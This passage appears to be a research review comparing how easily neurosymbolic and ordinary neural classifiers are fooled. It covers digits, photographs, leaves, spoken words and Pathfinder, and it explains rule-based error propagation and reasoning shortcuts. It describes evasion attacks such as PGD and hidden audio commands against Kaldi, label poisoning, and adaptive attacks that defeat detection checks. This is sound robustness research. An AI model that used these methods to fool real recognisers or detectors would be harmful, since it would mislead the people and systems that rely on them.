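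On the two-image task, the fit gives the network a $q$ of 4.1%, nearly twice that of the neurosymbolic classifier, even though two digits are easy to add. The network's backbone may also be easier to fool, since it learned its weights through different final layers. To separate the effect of the backbone from that of the final stage, a researcher could freeze one trained backbone and fit both kinds of final stage to it. Counting the misread digits after each attack would also show whether the sum is wrong more often than the digits are.

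Chen and Zhao tried an attack closer to this second test, aiming PGD at the digit predictions instead of the sum, with 50 steps and budgets from 0.03 to 0.11. At 0.11, accuracy on the attacked digit fell almost to zero. On sums of five digits, attacking one digit lowered the standard circuit's accuracy from 99.4% on clean images to below 40%. Attacking more digits within the same budget lowered it further. The low ASRs that Richards and colleagues measured at 0.03 therefore don't predict ASRs at larger budgets, although the two studies used different networks, and Chen and Zhao allowed only certain combinations of digits.

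In the same experiments, the circuit was more accurate at every budget than a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the same digits but combines them with a learned linear layer. This fits the idea that a learned final stage adds to the damage, but the circuit's digit recogniser was trained only on digit labels, while the concept bottleneck model's was trained on digit labels and sums together. Chen and Zhao did not test an ordinary network without concepts, so their experiment does not replicate the comparison by Richards and colleagues.

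### Training on less data and keeping fewer proofs

Richards and colleagues repeated the three-image tasks with 5%, 10% and 25% of the training data, using $k=3$.

| Training data | Classifier | Sum: clean accuracy | Sum: ASR | Count: clean accuracy | Count: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Network | 17.8% | 72.4% | 93.0% | 26.7% |
| 5% | Neurosymbolic | 91.7% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | Network | 27.9% | 73.9% | 96.0% | 19.9% |
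| 10% | Neurosymbolic | 94.5% | 9.6% | 96.8% | 7.8% |
| 25% | Network | 93.1% | 33.5% | 97.8% | 12.0% |
| 25% | Neurosymbolic | 96.4% | 8.1% | 97.8% | 7.5% |

The network had not learned to add with 5% or 10% of the data, so these results have the same problem as its sums of five digits. The last two rows of the counting results are more useful, since both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 97.8%. The attack succeeds against 12.0% of the network's correct answers and 7.5% of the neurosymbolic classifier's. The reported spread in ASR is one percentage point for the network and rounds to zero for the neurosymbolic classifier. The gap is smaller than the one for five images, but it is better evidence that the two classifiers really differ.

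The neurosymbolic classifier needs much less training data than the network to reach similar accuracy under attack. On counting, it reaches 86.0% with 5% of the data, while the network needs 25% to reach 86.1%. On sums, it reaches 81.2% with 5% of the data, slightly more than the 79.9% the network reaches with all of it. The program does the arithmetic, so the classifier only has to learn to recognise digits.

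The number of proofs, $k$, has little effect on the ASR. Across the six comparisons on the full data, the ASR with $k=5$ is slightly higher than with $k=3$ in five cases and 1.9 points lower in the sixth, so the average difference is less than a tenth of a point. Lowering $k$ to 1 after training also has little effect. On counting with three images, the ASR stays at 4.5% for the classifier trained with $k=3$ and falls from 5.0% to 4.8% for the one trained with $k=5$. The ASR changes by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and does not change on leaves.

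### Photographs and leaves

For CIFAR-10, Richards and colleagues used a larger backbone, ResNet-18. The ordinary network predicts one of the ten classes directly. The neurosymbolic version predicts eleven yes-or-no concepts, such as "is an animal", "has feathers" and "has wheels", and a program looks up the class with those properties. The researchers chose the smallest set of concepts that distinguishes all ten classes.

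The leaf task, LEAF-ID, has 11 species with 40 images of each. The neurosymbolic classifier predicts a leaf's shape (one of five), margin (one of six) and texture (one of four), and rules derive the species from these. The attack on leaves used the smaller budget of 0.007.

| Task | Classifier | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network | 77.2% | 97.2% | 2.2% |
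| CIFAR-10 | Neurosymbolic, k=1 | 71.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 71.3% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 70.8% | 96.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurosymbolic, k=10 | 71.1% | 95.9% | 2.9% |
| Leaves | Network | 86.3% | 60.0% | 34.5% |
| Leaves | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 81.8% | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Leaves | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 85.0% | 78.6% | 18.2% |
| Leaves | Neurosymbolic, k=10 | 80.9% | 67.9% | 26.0% |

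Richards and colleagues write that the neural network is more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 than the neurosymbolic classifiers, but their figures support this for only one of the four. The correction makes little practical difference, because all five classifiers do worse under attack than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

The four neurosymbolic classifiers also show roughly how much the ASR varies by chance. The CIFAR-10 program has one row of concepts for each class, so each answer probably has only one proof. If so, $k$ has no effect, and the four classifiers are four training runs of the same design. Their ASRs range from 94.3% to 97.3%, which includes the network's 97.2%.

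The rules may still have an effect on CIFAR-10, because when nearly every attack succeeds, there is little room for a difference to appear. Richards and colleagues lowered the budget for leaves to avoid this problem but kept it at 0.03 for CIFAR-10. A smaller budget might show that the rules lower the success rate, or that they raise it.

The rules may still help less here than on digits. Some of the concepts are not visible in the photographs. As Richards and colleagues point out, the table says an aeroplane "has wheels" even if they are retracted in the picture. The backbone may then have to recognise the aeroplane first and infer the wheels from that, which would leave the concept as easy to attack as the class. Some classes also differ by only one concept, such as cats and dogs, which the table distinguishes only by retractable claws.

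Although the leaf concepts are visible, the neurosymbolic classifiers keep only 18.2% to 26.0% of their accuracy under attack, while the network keeps 34.5%. The classifier with $k=5$ nearly matches the network on clean images but has the highest attack success rate, so its vulnerability could not have been predicted from clean accuracy alone. Ordinary corruptions don't produce the same gap. Under them, the network loses 30.2% of its accuracy and the neurosymbolic classifiers lose between 27.5% and 30.2%.

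The results on leaves suggest that the symbolic layer is a disadvantage, but they don't establish it. The neurosymbolic ASRs span 10.7 points, which is more than the 7.9 points between the network and the best of them. If $k$ makes no difference and all four results came from the same distribution, the network would have the lowest ASR one time in four by chance. The design may also have contributed to the higher neurosymbolic ASRs. Earlier work on this dataset used a separate network for each concept, whereas Richards and colleagues used one backbone for all three, so a change that disturbs the shape prediction may also disturb the margin and texture predictions.

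The tasks differ most clearly in what the program replaces. On digits, it replaces a calculation across several images that the network would otherwise have to learn. On CIFAR-10 and leaves, the program takes the properties of a single image and looks up the class. The network needs no such table, so it has less to learn in its final stage and the attacker has less to exploit there. Richards and colleagues similarly found that, among tasks on which both kinds of classifier are equally accurate, the neurosymbolic version did better only where the program counts or does arithmetic.

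### Later comparisons

Later studies have varied the design instead of repeating these experiments. In the closest comparison on photographs, *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same pretrained backbone. The concept model keeps that backbone frozen, so differences in backbone training are much less of a concern. They also tested only images on which the two classifiers agreed, so a difference in clean accuracy could not distort the result. However, a learned layer turns the concepts into a class, so the experiment tests the effect of concepts, not of fixed rules.

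Zhang and colleagues used a generator, a network that produces images from lists of numbers, instead of changing pixels. They either added noise to those numbers or switched individual concepts on or off before generating the image. They then measured how often each classifier changed its answer.

On images of 200 bird species, the concept model changed its answer more often than the other classifier at every strength of both methods, but only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On RIVAL-10, a set of larger photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, both classifiers almost never changed their answers. RIVAL-10 was therefore too easy a test to separate them, whereas CIFAR-10 was too hard.

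Zhang and colleagues then made RIVAL-10 harder by changing the number of concepts, with mixed results. When they switched the largest number of concepts, the 27-concept model changed its answer slightly less often than the network (9.29% against 9.42%), while the 36-concept model changed its answer slightly more often (3.11% against 2.65%). When they added new classes, the concept model tended to match or slightly beat the network under noise and small concept changes, but it became more sensitive when many concepts changed.

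They also ran Auto-PGD through the generator on the bird images. The concept model withstood attacks on the generator's input numbers better than the network did, but it withstood attacks on the concepts less well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains a disagreement in earlier work. Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that concept bottlenecks improved accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, while Sinha and colleagues argued in 2023 that the concepts were fragile and gave attackers a new target. Both can be right if robustness depends on what the attacker changes. Zhang and colleagues caution that their method does not replace tests with pixel changes, and that models may respond differently to real photographs than to generated ones.

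Other recent work differs more from the original comparison. In *NeuroShield*, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) use rules about shape and colour to supervise a network's training. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes from PNNL, where most of the researchers behind the 2025 comparison worked. It examines ISED, a method that trains neurosymbolic classifiers without passing gradients through the program. An attacker using PGD would have to find a substitute for those gradients or attack the concepts directly, as Chen and Zhao did.

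## Does a phoneme layer make speech classifiers harder to attack?

In the one direct comparison, a phoneme layer made speech classifiers easier to attack. Richards and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise single spoken words. PGD succeeded on 66% of the inputs that the ordinary network had classified correctly, and on 81% to 87% of those that the neurosymbolic classifiers had classified correctly. As in the leaf task, the neurosymbolic classifiers' program looks up the class of a single input from its properties and does no arithmetic.

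### Recognising 13 spoken words

The recordings come from Common Voice Clips, a collection of single words that people recorded online. The classes are the digits zero to nine, "hey", "yes" and "no". Richards and colleagues left out "Mozilla" because its phonemes are unusual. Both kinds of classifier use M5, a five-layer convolutional network that works directly on the sound wave. Each input is five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, or 80,000 numbers.

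The ordinary network gives each word one score. The neurosymbolic version has 144 outputs, one for each of 24 phonemes in each of six slots, and a Scallop program matches the phonemes in the slots to words.

PGD could change each audio sample by up to 0.001 and took 200 steps. If the samples range from −1 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is a thousandth of the maximum amplitude. How audible the change is depends on the recording. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out that limits on individual samples are a poor guide to what people hear, so they limit the signal-to-noise ratio instead, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the added noise. Noise that changed every sample by the full 0.001 would be 34 decibels below speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05, but only 14 decibels below speech with an average of 0.005.

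The last column below follows from the clean accuracy and the ASR.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 86.2% | 66.4% | 29.0% |
| Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 84.8% | 86.9% | 11.1% |
| Neurosymbolic, k=10 | 85.5% | 81.0% | 16.2% |
| Neurosymbolic, k=15 | 87.7% | 84.9% | 13.2% |
| Neurosymbolic, k=20 | 87.3% | 83.4% | 14.5% |

The attack reduces the network's correct answers from 862 to 290 out of 1,000 recordings. It reduces those of the neurosymbolic classifier with $k=15$ from 877 to 132, so poorer recognition of clean speech can't explain the difference. Chance variation between training runs probably can't either, because the four neurosymbolic attack success rates lie within 5.9 percentage points of each other and the lowest is 14.6 points above the network's. The number of proofs matters little here too, since setting $k$ to 1 at test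 time changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 points.

With less training data, both kinds of classifier nearly collapse under attack. These runs used $k=15$.

| Training data | Classifier | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Network | 44.6% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | Neurosymbolic | 42.1% | 98.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | Network | 57.9% | 97.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | Neurosymbolic | 55.8% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
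| 25% | Network | 75.6% | 90.0% | 7.6% |
| 25% | Neurosymbolic | 74.8% | 96.3% | 2.8% |

Random guessing among 13 words would be right 7.7% of the time, and none of these classifiers does better than that under attack. The rows for 25% are still useful because the two clean accuracies are within a point of each other and the reported spread in ASR is one point or less. In those rows, the network again has the lower ASR.

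Richards and colleagues report no test with ordinary background noise comparable to the fog and blur test on digits, so gradient masking remains a possible reason for the network's lower attack success rate.

The phoneme layer did have one advantage on clean recordings, where it could narrow the accuracy gap between groups of speakers who are well represented in the training data and groups who are not. Richards and colleagues found a gap of 6.5 points for the network. For the neurosymbolic classifiers, the gap shrank steadily as $k$ rose, from 11.2 points at $k=3$ to 2.6 at $k=20$. In every run on less data, their gap was one to two points smaller than the network's. Richards and colleagues did not report whether the attack affects some groups of speakers more than others.

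### How phoneme errors become a word error

Richards and colleagues don't list the phonemes they assigned to each word, but in a pronouncing dictionary "nine" is n-ay-n and "five" is f-ay-v. The words share a vowel and differ in two slots. Suppose the program scores each word by multiplying the probabilities of its phonemes, then picks the highest-scoring word. The probabilities below are invented, and the example ignores the three empty slots.

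| Recording of "nine" | Slot 1: n, f | Slot 2: ay | Slot 3: n, v | Score of "nine" | Score of "five" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.727 | 0.005 |
| Attack on both consonants | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.152 | 0.287 |
| Attack on the first consonant | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.086 |

On the clean recording, the first slot favours "nine" by 18 to 1 and the third by 8.5 to 1. Together they favour it by the product of the two, 153 to 1. The attacker has to bring that product below 1, by changing either slot or both. An attack on only one phoneme can therefore make the classifier confuse two words that differ in two phonemes.

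In the last row, the most probable phonemes spell f-ay-n, which isn't one of the 13 words. The program still answers "five" because that word has the highest score, though both scores are low.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Richards and colleagues offer no specific explanation for the result on speech. Several features of the design could have caused it, but the explanations below are conjectures.

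The network may not have learned phonemes, because the training labels give only the word. A dictionary could supply the phonemes for each slot but not when each one occurs, so nothing in training forces the first slot to respond to the start of the word. The network could recognise the whole word and then fill in the matching phonemes. A change that makes "nine" resemble "five" would then alter all the slots together.

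The phoneme layer also gives the attacker more outputs to disturb. A word's score is the product of its phonemes' probabilities, so lowering any of them lowers the score. An attack that reduces each probability by 30% lowers the score of a three-phoneme word by 66% and that of "seven", which has five phonemes, by 83%. In the digit-addition task, the attacker has to alter a separate image for each digit, whereas here one altered recording feeds every phoneme slot. If this explanation is right, longer words should be easier to attack, but Richards and colleagues do not give attack success rates for individual words.

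Some words also have similar pronunciations. In the dictionary, "nine" differs from "five", "one" and "no" in only two phoneme slots, where a missing phoneme counts as a difference. This count may overstate how different the words are, because some phonemes are easier to confuse than others. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) finds that attacks on DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, exploit systematic confusions between phonemes.

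Finally, the two kinds of classifier had different training losses, so the phonemes may not be responsible at all.

A set of variants on the same recordings could separate these explanations:

| Variant | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train both classifiers with the same loss | Different losses |
| Let each slot receive only the stretch of sound that contains its phoneme | Slots that don't track phonemes |
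| Replace the phonemes with made-up codes of one, three or six symbols, with no symbol shared between words in any slot | Number of outputs |
| Keep six symbols, but vary how many slots separate the words | Closeness of the words |

For example, if made-up codes that differ in all six slots were as easy to attack as real phonemes, closeness between codes would not explain the vulnerability. Each variant would need to be trained several times and tested at a range of attack budgets.

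There is little audio evidence beyond this experiment. None of the studies below compares attacks on otherwise matching classifiers with and without a phoneme layer, so the case against a phoneme layer depends on one dataset of 13 words and one attack budget.

### Sound detection with poisoned labels

Another neurosymbolic audio system has been tested under what its developers call adversarial conditions, but the attacker changes the training labels, not the recordings. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for patterns in city noise. A small network sorts one-second clips into ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and barking dogs. A DeepProbLog program then reports an event if the latest sound also occurred earlier within a window of two to five seconds. The training labels identify only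 the events, not the individual sounds.

Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *DeepProbCEP*, extended the work and also reported how often the network recognises single sounds.

| Window | Event accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no event" | Single-sound accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 86.6% | 90% | 67.0% |
| 3 seconds | 76.5% | 81% | 65.0% |
| 4 seconds | 70.7% | 73% | 65.0% |
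| 5 seconds | 64.0% | 66% | 64.1% |

The third column is a calculation that assumes ten equally common sounds in random order. *DeepProbCEP* confirms that "no event" is the most common answer in its test data. If the audio test data have the same mix, the detector is right slightly less often than a program that never reports an event. Event accuracy would then be a poor measure of the harm from poisoning. Accuracy on single sounds is more informative, since guessing would give about 10%.

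In the 2021 paper's poisoning test, the researchers replaced some of the event labels with random ones. Accuracy hardly fell when they replaced 20% of the labels. When they replaced 40% or more, some training runs still worked but others failed badly, and the researchers no longer considered the system reliable.

The 2023 paper adds targeted poisoning, in which the attacker relabels one kind of event as another. In the main tests, which used images of digits, overall accuracy barely changed, but at high poisoning rates the system missed almost every event of the targeted kind. Roig Vilamala and colleagues report that the audio results follow the same pattern at lower accuracy. They compared their system with ordinary networks only on correctly labelled digit images, so the poisoning tests don't show whether the rules helped. The tests also don't show how the system would respond to an evasion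 attack.

### Phonemes and grammar in full speech recognition

Some speech recognisers that transcribe whole sentences contain a much larger version of the phoneme layer. In Kaldi, a widely used toolkit, a neural network estimates the probabilities of phonetic units. A decoder then finds the most likely sentence by combining these probabilities with a grammar and a lexicon, which lists the units in each word.

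In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues made Kaldi transcribe sentences of their choice in up to 98% of cases. They aligned the target sentence with the recording, then used gradients to alter the recording so that the network's outputs moved towards that sentence. They used a model of human hearing, like the one in MP3 compression, to keep the changes where listeners would barely notice them. In a listening test, people understood the original words and none of the hidden ones. A ten-second recording took less than two minutes to prepare.

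Schönherr and colleagues' attack on Kaldi succeeded despite the recogniser's lexicon and grammar, because an attacker can choose a target sentence that obeys both. They attacked only Kaldi, so their result doesn't show whether a recogniser without these constraints would be easier or harder to fool.

Knowledge of language can also help the attacker. Xie and colleagues attacked live speech, where the attacker must prepare the noise before hearing the words it will cover. A language model predicts how the sentence will continue, and a second network uses the prediction to generate three seconds of noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a neural speech recogniser, from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate under the best earlier live attack. The predicted text accounted for up to 20 percentage points of the effect.

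When its noise started without delay, this attack also beat the PGD attack in the same study, even though PGD could use the whole recording and the correct transcript. This suggests that the study's PGD attack was far from the strongest possible.

One proposed defence trains the recogniser to tolerate disturbed phonemes. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) adds the perturbation $\delta$ to the phoneme representation $\mathcal{T}(x)$ instead of the audio $x$:

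$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\mathcal{T}(x)+\delta,\,y,\,\theta\big)\Big]$$

This method finds the small disturbance of the phonemes that does the most damage, then trains the recogniser to transcribe correctly despite it. This could make the later stages less sensitive to phoneme errors. But a small change in the audio may change $\mathcal{T}(x)$ by more than $\varepsilon$, which the training doesn't cover.

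### Checking a transcript for consistency

Rules can also test whether a recogniser's output is self-consistent. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposes transcribing the first part of a recording, often the first half, and comparing the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for normal speech, but they may differ if the recording contains noise an attacker has optimised for the whole recording.

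*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests this check against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker includes the shortened recordings in the loss, so that the noise also produces the target text in them. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), this defeats the check with very little extra noise.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still lists transcript consistency and cross-checking by several models among the defences for speech recognisers. It found no dedicated defence against backdoors in these systems.

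*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) detects attacks from the recogniser's output probabilities instead of its transcript. Its detectors separated targeted attacks from clean speech with an average AUROC of 99%, and from noisy speech with 97%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so these figures can't be compared with attack success rates. Some of the adaptive attacks tested in the paper got past the detectors, but the altered recordings were much noisier, which made them easier to detect by filtering.

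## How can rules spread an attack or hide a weak concept?

Attacks succeeded more often against the neurosymbolic classifiers than against ordinary networks on the leaf, speech and Pathfinder tasks, so rules may sometimes do harm. Rules that tie concepts together can spread an error from an attacked concept to another whose input the attacker never touched. Rules can also do harm during training, because a network that learns only from final answers can settle on concepts that don't mean what their names suggest, and this can't be detected from its accuracy.

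### One altered image, two wrong digits

Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, illustrates the first problem. A classifier reads two images of digits from 1 to 4, and a rule requires the digits to add up to 5. The images show a 1 and a 4. For the first image, the network gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 and a 2 a probability of 0.1. Its prediction for the second is close to a guess, with 0.251 for a 4 and just under 0.25 for each other digit.

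The classifier discards every pair of digits that breaks the rule, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total $Z$ so that they sum to 1. This is called conditioning on the rule. Two of the four pairs that add up to 5 have a probability of zero here, which leaves the two in the table. Teso then supposes that an attacker alters the first image so that its probabilities become 0.1 for a 1 and 0.9 for a 2.

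| Pair | Clean: before dividing | Clean: after dividing | Attacked: before dividing | Attacked: after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.226 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| Total $Z$ | 0.251 | | 0.250 | |

The rule helps on the clean images, raising the probability of the correct pair from 0.226 to 0.90. Under attack, a classifier without the rule would answer 2 and 4, with one digit wrong. The rule forbids that pair, so the classifier with the rule answers 2 and 3. Both digits are wrong, although the attacker changed only one image and the rule is true.

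This outcome depends on the poor prediction for the second image. After the attack, the correct pair is still chosen if the network assigns a 4 more than nine times the probability of a 3. With a clear second image, the same rule would therefore have undone the attack.

Teso concludes that making one network robust isn't enough, because fooling it can change any output that the rules connect to it. An attacker who knows the rules might also use them to find the smallest change that produces a chosen error. The argument uses assumed probabilities instead of attacks on real images, so it shows that errors can spread this way but not how often.

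### When a rule repairs the damage

The rule "A if and only if B" shows both outcomes. Imagine two cameras pointed at the same red traffic light. A means that the first camera's picture shows red, and B means the same for the second. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the network assigns to A and B. Only two combinations obey the rule, so

$$P(\text{both true}\mid\text{rule})=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

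The attacker alters only the first camera's picture and lowers $a$ to 0.01.

| $a$ | $b$ | Both true, $ab$ | Both false, $(1-a)(1-b)$ | Probability of red after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.00999 | 0.00099 | 0.91 |

In the first row, conditioning lowers the probability of B from 0.9 to 0.083, even though nobody attacked the second camera. In the second row, it raises the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.91 and restores the correct answer.

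The classifier answers "red" whenever $a$ is greater than $1-b$, so the attacker has to push $a$ below 0.1 in the first case and below 0.001 in the second. The more confident prediction determines the answer, whether or not it is correct. Such a rule protects a classifier only if the attacker can't make the network more confident in the wrong answer than it is in the right one elsewhere.

### Adding probabilities and conditioning on a rule

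This seems to conflict with the bound Chen and Zhao proved, under which fixed rules such as addition can't amplify a change in the concepts. But adding digits assigns all the probability of each combination to some sum, whereas conditioning discards some combinations and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Chen and Zhao's Theorem 3.4 bounds the largest change in the answer that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs. The change in the answer, measured by the total variation distance $d$, is at most the sum of the changes in the separate concepts.

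Conditioning has no such limit. In the two-camera example again, with $b=0.999$, raising $a$ from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the concepts by only 0.009 but raises the probability of red from 0.50 to 0.91. That change of 0.41 is more than 45 times the change in the concepts.

The amplification comes from dividing by a small number. Before the change, combinations that obey the rule had a total probability of only 0.002. To bound the effect, compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$ that give the permitted combinations totals of $Z_P$ and $Z_Q$, where $Z_P$ is at least as large as $Z_Q$. For any set $S$ of permitted combinations,

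$$\frac{P(S)}{Z_P}-\frac{Q(S)}{Z_Q}\;\le\;\frac{P(S)-Q(S)}{Z_P}\;\le\;\frac{d(P,Q)}{Z_P}$$

Conditioning can multiply a change by at most $1/Z_P$. When the concepts mostly agree with the rule, $Z_P$ is close to 1, so conditioning amplifies the change very little. A very small $Z_P$ is a sign that the predictions conflict with the rule, but a normal value doesn't rule out an attack. In Teso's example, $Z_P$ barely changes, from 0.251 to 0.250.

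The distinction may help explain the results of Richards and colleagues. When the rules add or count digits, every combination of digits has an answer. On CIFAR-10, the eleven yes-or-no concepts allow 2,048 combinations, only ten of which describe a class. In the speech task, most phoneme sequences spell none of the 13 words. The program picks the class with the highest score, and conditioning would not change that choice. If most of the probability falls on combinations that match no class, the class scores are small, and a small shift can reorder them.

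This is a conjecture, because Richards and colleagues don't report how much probability falls on such combinations. Ordinary networks also rescale their scores to produce probabilities, so rules aren't the only source of this amplification.

### Why the bound does not make the rules irrelevant

Chen and Zhao conclude from their theorem that a classifier's robustness depends only on the network that recognises the concepts, and that adding a probabilistic circuit does not affect robustness. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, and the actual change can be much smaller.

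If an attack makes a network that was certain an image showed a 7 equally certain that it shows a 1, the bound is 1 whether the rules add the digits or count 3s and 4s. But the attack changes only the sum, so the difference must come from the rules. Chen and Zhao's robust variant also shows that the final stage matters, since it uses the same trained network and circuit but combines their outputs differently.

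The theorem also assumes the network is already trained. Chen and Zhao trained their network on concept labels, separately from the circuit. In Scallop and DeepProbLog, the training signal usually passes through the rules, so the rules influence which concepts the network learns.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a classifier reaches the right answers through the wrong concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a training set of two additions, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read every digit correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums would then be 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the training error would still be zero. The mistake would show up only on a new pair, such as 4 and 2, which the network would add up to 7 instead of 6.

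Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a way to count such solutions. List every mapping $\alpha$ from true concepts $g$ to learned ones, and count those for which the rules $\beta$ still give the right answer on all the training data:

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big]$$

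One of these mappings is intended, and the rest are shortcuts. In one example, two images each show a 0 or a 1, a single network reads each image separately, and the training data cover all four pairs.

| How the network reads 0 and 1 | Are the digits different? | What is their sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | Always right | Always right |
| Swapped | Always right | Wrong for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 |
| Both as 0 | Wrong for unequal digits | Wrong unless both are 0 |
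| Both as 1 | Wrong for unequal digits | Wrong unless both are 1 |

Only the question about the difference allows a shortcut, and it allows just one; the question about the sum has none. More data wouldn't help with the difference question because the training data already contain every pair.

The number of shortcuts depends on the training data, the loss and the design of the network, as well as the rules. In the example with two additions, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set removes every shortcut. A loss that requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts prevents it from reading two different digits as the same one, but not from swapping them.

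In the 2023 experiments, 96.7% of the accurate DeepProbLog classifiers learned a shortcut when one network processed both images of an addition at once, even though the training data covered every pair of digits. None did when the network processed each image separately.

Separate processing isn't enough if the training data leave gaps. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained classifiers on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. They used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the sums but 0.3 on the digits.

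The same problem appeared on photographs from real driving, where DeepProbLog used 21 concepts to choose among four actions. It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Also training it on concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A rule such as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" helps explain how a model can choose the right action despite getting the concepts wrong, because a classifier that confuses red lights with pedestrians still stops correctly. If engineers reused its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at a pedestrian.

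None of these tests involved an attacker, and Corallo and colleagues classify reasoning shortcuts as a non-adversarial failure. But a developer who checks only the final answers would miss a badly learned concept, which might also be easy to attack.

### The single dot in Pathfinder

Pathfinder is the only task on which Richards and colleagues both found a shortcut and measured attacks. The task is to determine whether a line joins two dots in a 32 × 32 pixel image. The neurosymbolic classifier predicts 1,024 dot facts, one for each pixel, and 1,984 path facts, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels. Its program is meant to follow the path facts from one dot to the other. The ordinary network has the same convolutional backbone, followed by a linear layer that outputs yes or no.

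The last column below follows from the clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR).

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 72.6% | 71.3% | 20.8% |
| Neurosymbolic, k=1 | 72.7% | 97.1% | 2.1% |
| Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 73.4% | 99.0% | 0.7% |

The clean accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. Under attack, the network still classifies 208 of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 21 for the better neurosymbolic classifier, which uses $k=1$.

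Richards and colleagues plotted the predicted dots and paths over the images. They found the same pattern of facts in the same region of every image, wherever the real line was. The classifier gave its answer by switching a single dot on or off, so it was in effect making one prediction instead of 3,008. They saw this repeatedly and at several values of $k$. The program still followed its rules correctly, but the facts no longer described the image.

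### Did the shortcut cause the vulnerability?

Richards and colleagues describe the shortcut and the poor robustness as closely related, and one of their main conclusions is that classifiers with shortcuts are more vulnerable. This may be because an attacker has to change only one prediction if one dot decides the answer.

However, the ordinary network also reduces the image to a yes-or-no score, and an attacker only has to change that score. The shortcut makes the neurosymbolic classifier work much like an ordinary network, so it doesn't explain why the neurosymbolic classifier's attack success rate is 26 to 28 points higher. It is also unknown how the ordinary network reaches its answer. Its accuracy is 73% on a yes-or-no question, so it may not be tracing lines either.

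A classifier that did trace lines might be just as easy to attack. If the program multiplies the probabilities of the links along a path, a path of 30 links, each with a probability of 0.99, scores 0.74. Lowering each probability to 0.97 reduces the score to 0.40. An attacker could therefore change every link slightly or one link a lot. Richards and colleagues didn't test a neurosymbolic classifier without the shortcut, so their experiment doesn't show whether removing it would help.

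Their other tasks don't settle the question. The neurosymbolic classifiers were also easier to attack on leaves and speech, but the researchers report no check for shortcuts there. Counting 3s and 4s is more informative. The training labels for that task give only the count, so a network can't learn from them to tell a 7 from a 1, or a 3 from a 4. If the network predicts ten digits, as it does for sums, many of those predictions are probably wrong. Yet the ASR for counting was among the lowest in the study. An attack's success depends on how easily a small change can alter the feature that decides the answer. For counting, that feature is whether a digit is either a 3 or a 4, rather than some other digit, and a network can learn this from the labels.

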